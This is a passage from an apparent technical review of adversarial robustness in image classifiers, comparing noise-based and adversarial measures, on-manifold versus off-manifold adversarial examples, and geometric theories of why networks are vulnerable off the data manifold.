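| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0% |
| With adversarial examples | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

Training with noise cut the violation fraction at 8/255 from 2.36% to 0.88% but did not improve robustness to AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Training with adversarial examples improved both measures but lowered accuracy on clean images. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern widely enough to cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate noise-training methods.

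The flat-boundary formula helps explain the zeros. In the ordinary network, about 90% of the images had an estimated violation fraction of 1% or less, so most of the errors came from the other 10%. A fraction of 1% corresponds to a flat boundary at a distance of only 0.04. For images with smaller fractions, the boundary is probably farther away but still well within an attacker's reach. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 samples per image, too few to distinguish a fraction of one in ten thousand from one in a billion.

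The measure also stops ranking networks reliably once they are fairly robust. The six networks trained with different kinds of adversarial examples scored between 99.27% and 99.63% under noise at 8/255. The two with the highest noise scores had the lowest accuracy under attack.

Noise training may do better under ideal conditions. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) used a controlled visual task and approximated training on unlimited data. Restricting adversarial examples to the data manifold cut adversarial errors by 90%, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. The failure of noise training on CIFAR-10 could therefore be partly due to limited data or too little noise.

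The two measures can even move in opposite directions. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, train on adversarial examples but give less weight to the most extreme ones. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this raised the share of correct answers under noise of scale 0.2 from 77.03% with standard adversarial training to 80.62%, but lowered accuracy under the PGD attack from 45.80% to 32.53%. The same trade-off appeared with a second network design and on CIFAR-100, so an engineer who selected networks by noise tolerance alone would choose the one that is easier to attack each time.

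### Uses of a small-box fraction

The fraction directly estimates the failure rate if the real disturbance resembles the assumed noise, as some sensor errors might. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) points out that existing measures assume a noise distribution even though the real one is rarely known in practice, and proposes learning a conservative distribution instead.

Baluta and colleagues describe a use in which the analyst does know the distribution. Randomized smoothing, a defence against attacks, runs the network on many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and returns the class that the network chooses most often. The result depends on the fraction of noisy copies that the network gets wrong, not on the distance to the nearest error. A network with a nearby but rare error can therefore be a better choice than one whose errors are farther away but more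 common.

A noise test can also expose a defence that doesn't work. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that appeared to resist attacks only because they gave the attack no useful gradient. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. But passing such a test is not enough to show that a defence works, as the noise-trained network in PRBench shows.

Changes in weather and lighting need separate tests. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained on Gaussian noise of up to $\sigma=0.1$. Training with noise raised accuracy from 59.3% to 91.8% on images with shot noise, which is random camera noise. But accuracy fell from 92.2% to 58.9% on images with altered contrast, and from 90.4% to 71.5% on images with artificial fog. Real cameras photograph fog, and an engineer who compared these two networks only on noise would pick the one that is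 less accurate on foggy images.

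## How are on-manifold and off-manifold adversarial examples told apart?

A regular adversarial example comes from a small change in any direction that fools the network without altering the true label. An on-manifold adversarial example must also be a natural image. Fog and the faint noise from a gradient attack can both make a network err, but a foggy photograph is still a natural image, while the noise probably produces an image that no camera would record. A verifier that checked only natural images would find only the on-manifold examples, so it matters which kind the usual attacks produce. To find out, researchers need a way to decide whether an image lies on the manifold.

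### Letters from a known generator

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset with a known manifold. They took the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them to make 28-by-28-pixel images. The program that draws these letters acts as a decoder, the part of a generative model that turns latent numbers into an image. For a given letter and font, six numbers determine the image, so the manifold has at most six dimensions in a 784-dimensional space.

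Let $f(\tilde x)$ be the class that the network gives to a changed image $\tilde x$, and $p(y\mid\tilde x)$ the true probability that this image has label $y$. If the original image had label $y$, then $\tilde x$ is an on-manifold adversarial example when

$$f(\tilde x)\ne y\quad\text{but}\quad p(y\mid\tilde x)>p(y'\mid\tilde x)\ \text{ for every other label } y'.$$

The manifold doesn't appear in the formula, but the true probabilities only make sense for images that the data source can produce. For the two-pixel camera, the first pixel is brighter when the lamp is at 40 degrees. If a network outputs "second" for the picture taken at 43 degrees, that picture is an on-manifold adversarial example. The picture at 47 degrees can't be one, because the second pixel is brighter at that angle.

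To find such examples, Stutz and colleagues attack the latent numbers instead of the pixels. Starting from an image's latent vector $z$, they look for a change $\zeta$ that solves

$$\max_{\zeta}\ \mathcal L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),y\big)\quad\text{with every entry of }\zeta\text{ between }-\eta\text{ and }\eta,$$

where the loss $\mathcal L$ measures how wrong the network's answer is and $\eta$ is 0.3. The search follows the gradient of the loss back through the network and the decoder. Since the decoder draws every candidate, no candidate can leave the manifold. Their regular attack searches the pixels in the same way and may change each pixel by up to 0.3.

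Nobody has a perfect decoder for real images, so Stutz and colleagues trained approximate ones for handwritten digits (EMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and faces (CelebA). They used VAE-GANs, in which an autoencoder compresses an image into a few latent numbers and rebuilds it, while a critic penalises results that look unrealistic. They trained one for each class, so that a decoder for 5s would produce only 5s and the attack would not change the image's true label.

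The attack found on-manifold adversarial examples in all four datasets, although they were significantly harder to find than regular ones. The changes made sense to a human. One removed the tail of an 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover. The regular attack's changes looked like random noise.

### The projection test

Stutz and colleagues then measured how far regular adversarial examples lie from the manifold. For each attacked letter, they searched for the six numbers whose image came closest to it. The closest image was almost always the original letter, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the perturbation's length. Such a perturbation leaves the manifold at nearly a right angle.

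For the digits, they approximated the manifold near each image by a flat surface through that image, spanned by the directions to its 50 nearest neighbours in the dataset. They then used least squares to find the point on the surface closest to the adversarial example. Regular adversarial examples again lay about one perturbation length from the surface, while those from the latent attack lay closer.

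Random noise would also make nearly a right angle with a low-dimensional surface. For a 6-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space, the perpendicular part of the noise is about 99.6% as long as the noise itself, and for a 50-dimensional surface about 97%. The test therefore shows that regular adversarial examples lie off the manifold, but not that attacks point away from it more than random noise does.

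Some background pixels have the same value in every digit image, so an attack that changes one of them creates an image with zero probability under the data distribution. This is true of the dataset, but a scanner would also record some noise in the background.

### Do on-manifold examples behave like test errors?

An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that the data source could have produced, so it could have turned up in the test set. Stutz and colleagues conclude that resistance to such examples is essentially generalisation, the ability to classify new images correctly. They tested this by training five networks at each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew, the test error and the success rate of the latent attack fell, while the success rate of the regular attack hardly changed. The link between the latent attack's success rate and test error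 was clear for the letters and digits and weaker for clothing, where the learned decoder was less accurate.

They also trained networks with on-manifold adversarial examples. This lowered the test error considerably for the letters, where they used the true decoder, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller for the digits and mostly disappeared for clothing.

Kindermans and Staats used a program to recompute the correct label after every change to an image, so they didn't have to assume that attacks leave it unchanged. Their task was to classify whether a curve in a 60-by-60-pixel image crosses itself. After training on 66 million images, their network was 98.75% accurate. The most effective latent attack lowered accuracy to 94.8%, while a pixel attack of length 0.15, which is very hard to see, lowered it to 12.86%. Larger latent attacks were less effective because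 they often changed the correct label or made the curve easier to classify.

The images on which the latent attack caused errors were closer than typical images to the point where the true answer changes. In many of them, a human would struggle to see whether the curve crosses itself. The images on which the pixel attack caused errors did not tend to be closer to that point, and some showed curves with large, obvious loops.

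### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

On-manifold errors can be close to almost every input, even when the test error is too small to measure. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) showed this using two spheres in 500-dimensional space with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. Each data point is a random point on one of the spheres, and the network classifies the point by which sphere it is on. The manifold and the true label of every point on it are known exactly.

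They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. It made no errors on 10 million test points from each sphere. They then ran an attack that stayed on the sphere by rescaling the point to its original distance from the centre after each gradient step. The attack stopped at the first error. On the inner sphere, it found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

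A theorem in the same paper explains how errors can be so rare and so close. Let $\mu$ be the share of the inner sphere that a network misclassifies, and $d$ the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error on it. Whatever the network, $d$ is at most of the order of $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt n$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The best possible value is close to

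$$d\approx\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}.$$

The proof starts from a known geometric result that, among all error sets of a given size, a cap is the farthest on average from the rest of the sphere. A cap is the piece that a flat cut removes. If the cut is perpendicular to the first coordinate axis, the cap contains the points whose first coordinate exceeds some value. For a random point on a sphere of radius 1, that coordinate is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.045 for $n=500$. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere begins 2.33 standard deviations from zero, at $2.33/22.4\approx 0.10$. Most points have a first coordinate near zero, so they are about 0.10 from the cap. Therefore, if a network has a 1% error rate on this sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about 0.10, wherever the errors lie.

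Reducing the error rate increases this distance very slowly. Doubling it to 0.21 would require the error rate to fall from 1% to about 2 in a million. After 10 million correct answers on the inner sphere, the true error rate is probably below 3 in 10 million. At that rate the best possible distance is 0.22, which is not much more than the measured 0.18.

The manifold here is very different from those of the letters and curves, so the results need not conflict. Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, so only one direction leads off it. Photographs, by contrast, have perhaps a few dozen strong directions of variation and thousands of directions that lead off the manifold. The bound depends on the sphere's own dimension. For a sphere with 26 dimensions, the highest estimate that Pope and colleagues obtained for CIFAR-10, the same formula gives $2.33/\sqrt{27}\approx 0.45$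 at a 1% error rate, nearly half the radius. In the experiments, the search found no errors when the space had fewer than 100 dimensions.

Gilmer and colleagues also checked whether a similar bound could hold for MNIST. They constructed a set that contains 1% of the digit images, yet the average distance from a digit image to the set is 6.59. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. So a low error rate on real digits doesn't alone force errors to be this close, and some other feature of the network must be responsible.

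On-manifold errors are avoidable even for the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, so they could calculate, without searching, whether it made any errors. After training on a million points, the network classified 20 million test points correctly, but its boundary had the wrong length along 325 of the 500 axes. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors anywhere on either sphere. This supports Stutz's link between on-manifold errors and generalisation, but it shows that a network can make no errors on a finite test set even when a search on the manifold would easily find some.

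### Attacks confined to a local surface

For real images, attacks on and off the manifold can be compared by pixel distance. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) did this in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. To approximate the manifold near an image, they compressed the image to $k$ latent numbers with an autoencoder, changed each number slightly, and recorded how the rebuilt image changed. The $k$ recorded changes span a flat surface, which serves as the approximation.

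At each step, their attack computes the gradient, projects it either onto this surface or onto the directions perpendicular to the surface, rescales the result to a fixed length, and adds it to the image. The attack stops when the network's answer changes. On CIFAR-10, the on-manifold version made a plane look more like a bird by recolouring it and shortening its wings, while the off-manifold version added faint noise around the plane.

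The unrestricted attack needed an average distance of about 1.0 on MNIST, 0.30 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on ImageNet. Off-manifold attacks needed only 1% to 3% more, while on-manifold attacks had to go several times as far. In the table, the last row shows what Fawzi's flat-boundary formula $\sqrt{n/k}$ predicts for an attack confined to $k$ random directions:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
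| Latent numbers $k$ | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Pixel values $n$ | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| On-manifold distance, relative to unrestricted | 3.64 | 6.23 | 5.70 |
| Predicted for $k$ random directions | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

On-manifold attacks have to go farther mainly because they have so few directions to use. The manifold's directions were slightly more useful than the same number of random ones on ImageNet, nearly twice as useful on MNIST, and less useful only on CIFAR-10. The on-manifold distance for CIFAR-10 may be a little too high, because the attack took steps of length 1.2 and could overshoot the boundary.

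A second measurement agrees with this. Shamir and colleagues divided the length of each unrestricted perturbation by the length of its part along the surface. The average ratio $R$ was 3.68 on MNIST, 5.59 on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 on ImageNet. If the boundary is flat, the shortest attack runs perpendicular to it, and an attack confined to the surface has to go $R$ times as far. An attack confined to directions perpendicular to the surface has to go $1/\sqrt{1-1/R^2}$ times as far, which is 1.04, 1.02 and 1.02 for the three datasets. The measured off-manifold distances were 1.03, 1.01 and 1.02 times the unrestricted ones. These are close to the values for a flat boundary, so explaining them doesn't require each off-manifold direction to be unusually weak.

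*Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) split adversarial perturbations for a network trained on CIFAR-10 into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. Batches of images whose perturbations had a larger part along the manifold tended to have a lower loss. This fits the idea that the perpendicular part raises the loss most, although it is only a correlation across batches.

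### Do on-manifold attacks succeed more often?

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, report that on-manifold attacks have higher success rates than off-manifold ones. This looks like a contradiction of Stutz and colleagues, who found on-manifold examples harder to obtain. Xiao and colleagues used two approximations to the manifold. In the first experiment, they attacked the latent numbers of a generative model that also takes the class label as an input. These are the accuracies that remained after each attack:

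| Dataset and training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST, on pixel attacks | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10, on pixel attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet, on pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Against ordinary networks, the latent attack did better only on CIFAR-10, by two percentage points. All the large differences were for networks trained on pixel attacks.

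Even these differences depend on the sizes of the two attacks. On CIFAR-10, the pixel attack could change each value by up to 8/255, and the latent attack had a budget of 0.1. These budgets can't be converted into each other, because a small latent change can alter a large part of the picture. Xiao and colleagues chose the latent budgets by looking at the quality of the generated images, and they acknowledge that the distance in pixels can be large. On MNIST their latent budget was 1, compared with 0.3 for Stutz and colleagues. If the two latent spaces have similar scales, the larger budget alone could make on-manifold examples much easier to find.

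In the second experiment, Xiao and colleagues calculated the principal directions of the training images in each class. They confined one attack to the 500 directions along which the images vary most, which they treated as the manifold, and another to the 500 along which the images vary least. Both attacks had the same limit on pixel distance. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell to 12% under the first attack and 22% under the second. An attack that could use all 3,072 directions lowered it to 5.27%.

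This comparison is fairer, but 500 directions is about 19 times the highest dimension that Pope and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10. The first 500 principal directions also span a flat space that contains many unnatural images, such as a photograph of a horse with a smooth smudge added. The experiment shows that 500 directions in which images vary a lot are more useful to an attacker than 500 in which they hardly vary. It doesn't compare the manifold with everything perpendicular to it, because the off-manifold attack couldn't use most of the remaining directions.

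The difference was smaller for a network trained to resist attacks. With 1,000 directions each, the accuracies were 58.74% and 66.43%. In the paper's text, the lower figure is for the directions with the least variation, which is presumably a mistake because it contradicts the paper's conclusion.

These are the set-ups side by side:

| Study | Manifold for the attack | Limit or measure | Result |
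|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | Known or learned decoder | Change of 0.3 per latent number | On-manifold examples harder to find |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Exact spheres with 499 dimensions | Distance to the first error | Errors close to almost every point |
| Shamir and colleagues | Flat surface from an autoencoder | Pixel distance | On-manifold errors 4 to 6 times as far away |
| Xiao and colleagues, decoder | Learned decoder | Different units for each attack | Latent attack stronger on robust networks |
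| Xiao and colleagues, directions | 500 or more principal directions | Same pixel distance | Directions with more variation more useful |

Most of the conflict between the results comes from measuring them in different units. Shamir and colleagues found that on-manifold attacks need larger total changes, while Xiao and colleagues found that high-variance directions are more effective when on-manifold and off-manifold attacks may use the same number of directions. Both can be true because there are far more off-manifold directions than on-manifold ones. Xiao and colleagues also agree with Stutz that regular attacks concentrate on directions that leave the manifold.

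On CIFAR-10, training on pixel attacks raised a network's accuracy under the pixel attack from 5.39% to 50.18%, but under the latent attack only from 3.41% to 8.51%. Training on latent attacks gave 26.66% accuracy under the latent attack and 3.21% under the pixel attack. A network trained on both reached 28.54% under the latent attack and 49.77% under the pixel attack. An engineer who wants protection from both kinds of attack therefore has to train and test for both.

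### The verdict depends on the generator

For real images, all of these methods compare an adversarial example with an approximation of the manifold, and the error in that approximation is often larger than the adversarial perturbation.

With Shamir's autoencoders, for example, the average distance between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction was 7.88, while the unrestricted attack moved the image by only about 0.30. On ImageNet the two distances were 38.8 and 0.15. The paper also reports mean squared errors, which imply much smaller reconstruction distances of about 0.55 for CIFAR-10 and 3.9 for ImageNet, but even these are larger than the attacks. The test therefore has to assume that the learned surface has the same orientation at the real image as at its reconstruction. Shamir and colleagues trained the autoencoders on only two classes per dataset, planes and cars for CIFAR-10 and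 goldfish and white sharks for ImageNet.

If a decoder can't generate some natural images, the latent attack will miss any classifier errors on them, and on-manifold adversarial examples will look rarer than they are. They will look too common if the decoder generates unnatural images that the attack can exploit. Stutz and colleagues saw this second problem in an irregular letter A from a learned decoder, and more often on CelebA, where most of the supposed on-manifold faces were not very realistic.

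A latent attack starts from a reconstruction of the photograph, and the network may misclassify that reconstruction before the attack changes anything. Xiao's comparison gives accuracy on the original images but not on unchanged reconstructions, so it doesn't show how many of the errors come from reconstruction.

Using a separate decoder for each class doesn't guarantee correct labels either. Kindermans and Staats point out that a handwritten 7 and a handwritten 1 can be indistinguishable. A decoder for 7s could therefore generate an image that most people would read as a 1, and the attack would count the network's answer "1" as an error.

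Even a better decoder would not settle which images count as natural. Kindermans and Staats mention that different lenses distort images differently and that compression adds artefacts, so one photograph can have many recorded versions. By training with Gaussian noise, they in effect widened the definition of a natural image. The noise moved each training image by about 4.8 on average, so an attack of length 0.15 stayed well inside the range of the training data. Accuracy under this attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. Attacks of this size produced images that were off-manifold for the clean data but on-manifold for the noisy data.

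### Tests with diffusion models

Diffusion models generate more realistic images than the VAE-GANs of 2018, so they should approximate the manifold better. In *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024) used one to test existing adversarial examples. They took clean and attacked images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ran the model backwards to turn each one into a noise vector, and ran it forwards to rebuild an image. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups of rebuilt images apart. The classifier did this well enough that they call the result compelling evidence that adversarial examples do not align with the model's learned manifold.

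Attacked and clean images differ systematically after this process, but so can two groups of natural images. A similar classifier might separate daytime photographs from nighttime ones, for example. A useful control would be to train the classifier on photographs from two different cameras. If it separated those as easily, its success with adversarial examples would be weak evidence about whether they lie on the manifold.

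A diffusion model can also supply the local surface for a projection test. *GeoEdit* (2026) makes many small random changes to an image's latent vector, runs the model on each, and finds the main directions in which the resulting images differ. These directions estimate the surface tangent to the manifold at that point, with an error bound that depends on the manifold's curvature. The method is for editing images, but its estimate could replace the one that Stutz and colleagues made from 50 neighbours.

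Most recent work uses diffusion models and other generators to create adversarial examples rather than to judge whether they are on the manifold, and the methods differ in how strictly they keep to it. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes the compressed version of an image inside a diffusion model's autoencoder and skips the diffusion process. That process makes natural images likely, so without it the decoder may produce an image that the full model wouldn't generate.

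*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) deliberately drops the strict constraint that the result lie on the decoder's manifold. The method decodes an image's latent vector before and after a change, then adds the difference between the two results to the original photograph. This avoids replacing the photograph with an imperfect copy. It also allows up to $2k$ dimensions of change, whereas a decoder with $k$ latent numbers can only reach a set of at most $k$ dimensions. By a strict test the result lies off the decoder's manifold, but so does the original photograph if the decoder can't reproduce it exactly.

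*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) treats being on-manifold as a matter of degree. Its attack pulls each intermediate image towards a learned manifold while limiting the total change. A stronger generative model can keep the images closer to the manifold but needs more computation. Researchers who attack the same photograph with different generators could therefore disagree about whether the result is on-manifold.

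The problem is smaller when the generator is the data source. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) attacks detectors of AI-generated images by changing the starting noise from which Stable Diffusion makes an image, rather than the finished image. Every result is still a generated image, so a detector that classifies it as a photograph is wrong, and there is no need to assume that the attack preserved the label. In the paper's comparisons, these images looked realistic and matched their text prompts, unlike those from pixel attacks. This leaves open whether the generator would plausibly draw that starting noise by chance.

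The same idea would allow a cleaner test for ordinary classifiers. One could generate a large set of labelled images with a diffusion model, train a classifier on them, and attack it both by changing the pixels and by changing the diffusion model's starting noise. As with Stutz's letters, the data source would be known, but the images would look much more like photographs. The labels would still need checking, because a prompt for a cat can produce an image of something else.

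Human judges are an alternative to a learned manifold. *SCOOTER* (2025) is a framework for having people evaluate adversarial examples that are not limited to small pixel changes. It collected 50 annotations for each of three diffusion-based attacks, based on what it calls a naive hypothesis that these would do better than attacks that alter colours. People can reject a distorted face without a generator for comparison. But they can't see a change of one brightness level per pixel, so they would accept many regular adversarial examples as natural photographs.

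## Why are networks weak in directions that leave the manifold?

Training changes a network's weights in response to the training images, so it can only shape the network's behaviour in directions in which those images vary. In other directions, the behaviour depends on the network's random starting weights, small amounts of noise in the images and the training algorithm. Most theories of regular adversarial examples start from this idea, but they differ on which of these influences matters most and whether longer training would remove the weakness.

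### A linear classifier and data on a line

Suppose all the training data lie on a line in a plane. Let $x_1$ be the position along the line and $x_2$ the distance from it, so every training point has $x_2=0$. Points at $x_1=5$ belong to class A and points at $x_1=-5$ to class B. A linear classifier computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and predicts A if this score is positive. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the matching coordinate of the training points. Since $x_2$ is always zero, $w_2$ keeps its random starting value.

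Say that value is 0.1, and that training has so far raised $w_1$ to 0.2, which gives the points in class A a score of 1. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to move such a point a distance of 5 along the line, or $1/0.1=10$ at a right angle to it, so the untrained weight does little harm.

Suppose the same line lies in the space of CIFAR-10 images, where 3,071 directions are perpendicular to it, and each of these has an untrained weight of 0.1 or −0.1. These weights form a vector of length $0.1\sqrt{3071}\approx 5.54$. An attacker who follows that vector reaches the boundary after a distance of only $1/5.54\approx 0.18$, which is less than one brightness level per pixel value if the change is spread evenly. The classifier still labels all the training data correctly, and the attack does not move the point closer to class B.

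### Codimension and the balls around training images

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that codimension, which is 3,071 in this example, makes networks vulnerable. They model each class as a manifold. To withstand every attack of length $r$, a classifier must be right throughout the tube of radius $r$ around the manifolds, but it can easily be right on the manifolds and wrong in much of the tube.

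Adversarial training tries to prevent this by training on the worst input found in a ball around each training image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that these balls cover very little of the tube. The volume of $N$ balls is at most $N$ times the volume of one. Dividing this by the volume of a tube around a $k$-dimensional manifold $M$ gives

$$\text{share covered}\le \frac{N r^k}{\mathrm{vol}_k(M)}\cdot\frac{\pi^{k/2}\,\Gamma\left(\frac{n-k}{2}+1\right)}{\Gamma\left(\frac n2+1\right)}\approx\frac{N r^k}{\mathrm{vol}_k(M)}\left(\frac{2\pi}{n-k}\right)^{k/2},$$

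provided that $r$ is small enough for the tube not to overlap itself. For a fixed number of training images, the share goes to zero as the codimension grows.

One of their test datasets contains flat squares with sides of length 20. Balls of radius 1 around a grid of 225 training points can cover a whole square. For $k=2$ the second factor is exactly $2\pi/n$, so the balls fill at most $\frac{225}{400}\cdot\frac{2\pi}{n}\approx 3.5/n$ of the tube. In 502 dimensions that is 0.7%. The fraction is small because almost all of the tube's volume lies near its outer surface, where each ball narrows to a point. A typical point of this tube is about 0.998 away from the square, and at that distance a ball's cross-section parallel to the square has a radius of only 0.06. For a flat 26-dimensional manifold among CIFAR-10 images, the balls around a grid dense enough to cover the manifold fill only about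 $10^{-24}$ of the tube.

The theorem limits what training on balls can guarantee, but a network may still classify points outside them correctly. In the PRBench comparison, for example, the network trained on adversarial examples kept 46% accuracy on test images under attack, even though most of them lie well outside the balls around training images.

High codimension doesn't make every classifier weak either. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point. Moving away from a flat manifold at a right angle adds the same amount to the squared distance from every point on it, so the closest one stays closest. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that such a classifier is right throughout the tube if the training points are dense enough. In one construction, training on balls needs at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many points to do the same. On the squares, the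 nearest-neighbour classifier was perfect at every codimension with 450 training points. Adversarially trained networks became easier to fool as the codimension rose, and even with 6,498 points they were less robust.

A follow-up, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019), replaced the ball around each training image with the region of inputs closer to that image than to any other training image. This improved on the best MNIST results of the time and was competitive on CIFAR-10.

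Their evidence that attacks head away from the manifold is weaker. They trained networks to separate two circles with the same centre and measured the angle between each adversarial perturbation and the directions perpendicular to the circle. The last column shows what random directions would give:

| Codimension | Perturbations within 10° | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
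| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At codimension 500, random noise would pass this test more often than the attacks did. At codimension 1, the attacks clearly differ from noise, but the only perpendicular direction there runs towards or away from the other circle, so it is also the direct route to the other class.

### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues proposed the dimpled manifold model to explain why the decision boundary comes so close to the data. They imagine natural images as a flat sheet in the middle of a three-dimensional box, with pictures of cats and guacamole mixed across it. In their model, the boundary becomes a second sheet that lies almost on top of the first, passing slightly below the cats and slightly above the guacamole, instead of standing upright and cutting the first sheet into regions.

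Training shapes the decision boundary in two phases. In the first, which is usually fast, the boundary moves towards the sheet of images until it lies close to it. In the second, slower phase, the boundary develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. An attacker then only has to move a cat picture down through the boundary, into a vast region of images that the network classifies as guacamole although they don't look like guacamole.

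Near the sheet, we can write the network's score as $g(p)+bh$, where $p$ is the position on the sheet, $h$ the height above it and $b$ the slope in the vertical direction. The boundary then lies at height $-g(p)/b$. If $g=1$ at a cat picture and $b=10$, an attacker has to move the picture only 0.1 off the sheet to reach the boundary. Shamir and colleagues argue that training favours a large $b$ because the boundary then needs only gentle bends. But on a perfectly flat sheet, $h$ is zero for every training image, so $b$ has no direct effect on the training loss. Something else has to make $b$ large, such as the starting weights or curvature of the sheet.

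Both phases are visible in small networks trained on a line in a plane and on a plane in three dimensions. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary. That distance fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, which fits the clinging phase. But the average doesn't show the shape of the boundary, and it was already quite small before training.

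The large number of off-manifold directions could explain the short attacks in their experiments, even without a steep slope in each direction.

### Weights that never train

A proof for real, if small, networks came from Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. Their network has $m$ neurons and computes

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m u_i\max(0,\,w_i\cdot x),$$

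with the sign of $N(x)$ as its answer. Only the weight vectors $w_i$ train. Their entries start as random numbers with variance $1/n$. The data lie in a flat subspace, which leaves $\ell$ of the $n$ directions perpendicular to it. Each training step adds multiples of training images to $w_i$, and these all lie in the subspace. The perpendicular part of every $w_i$ therefore stays at its starting value, as in the linear example.

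Melamed and colleagues prove that the perpendicular part of the network's gradient at an input $x$ in the subspace has length at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{a\,\ell}{2mn}}$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$, where $a$ is the number of neurons that are active at $x$. If half of them are active and $\ell$ is close to $n$, this is about 0.5. The score, meanwhile, stays fairly small near the boundary. Once the lowest score on the training data reaches the order of $(\log n)^2$, the loss has almost no gradient left and training effectively stops. An image whose values are around 1 has length $\sqrt n$, which is much larger for large $n$.

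A second theorem shows that adversarial examples exist, which a large gradient at one point doesn't prove, since the slope could change a short distance away. The theorem uses a direction equal to the sum of the perpendicular parts of all the weight vectors with $u_i<0$, minus the sum of those with $u_i>0$. In high dimensions these random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so a step in this direction raises the input to every neuron with $u_i<0$ and lowers the input to every neuron with $u_i>0$. A step in this direction or its reverse flips the network's answer for any input in the subspace, and only the length of the step depends on the input.

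At realistic sizes, however, the theorem guarantees very little. It requires $\ell\ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2n)$, which allows at most eight neurons for CIFAR-10 and about 200 for ImageNet. If a quarter of the neurons are active and count against the current answer, the guaranteed step is about 45 times the score, while the diagonal of the CIFAR-10 input box is 55. Melamed and colleagues call the condition on $\ell$ a limitation of their proof technique, and their experiments suggest that the effect is broader. They trained a three-layer network on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Smaller starting weights in the first layer made attacks outside this subspace longer but barely changed the length of attacks inside it.

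The other remedy they analyse is a penalty on large weights. At a learning rate $\eta$ and penalty strength $\lambda$, each training step multiplies the perpendicular part by $1-\eta\lambda$. With a constant learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0005, both common values, only 2% of the perpendicular part remains after 78,000 steps.

### Weights that learn from small shifts

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, consider data that almost fit in a flat subspace. The data form clusters, each belonging to one class. All clusters vary along the same $k$ directions, but each has its own random shift, with variance $\tau^2$ per coordinate, that moves it slightly off the common subspace. Each image also contains a little noise.

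They assume that training runs to convergence. An earlier theorem by Lyu and Li then applies, according to which the weights approach, up to scale, a solution to the conditions for the widest margin between the classes. At such a solution, each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of training images, so it splits into two parts:

$$w_i^{\text{on}}=\sum_j c_{ij}\,x_j^{\text{on}},\qquad w_i^{\text{off}}=\sum_j c_{ij}\,(\text{shift}_j+\text{noise}_j)^{\text{off}}.$$

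Haldar and colleagues call the second part "volatile biases". All images in a cluster share the same shift, so on natural data this part adds an almost constant amount to the neuron's input, as a bias would. An attacker who moves an image off the subspace can change that amount.

Their main theorem gives upper bounds on the attack that is needed. Let $g=n-k$ be the dimension gap. For a fixed number of clusters, balanced between the classes, an attack off the subspace needs a length of at most the order of

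$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{g\tau^2}}\qquad\text{and a change per coordinate of at most the order of}\qquad \frac{k\sqrt{\log 2g}}{g\tau}.$$

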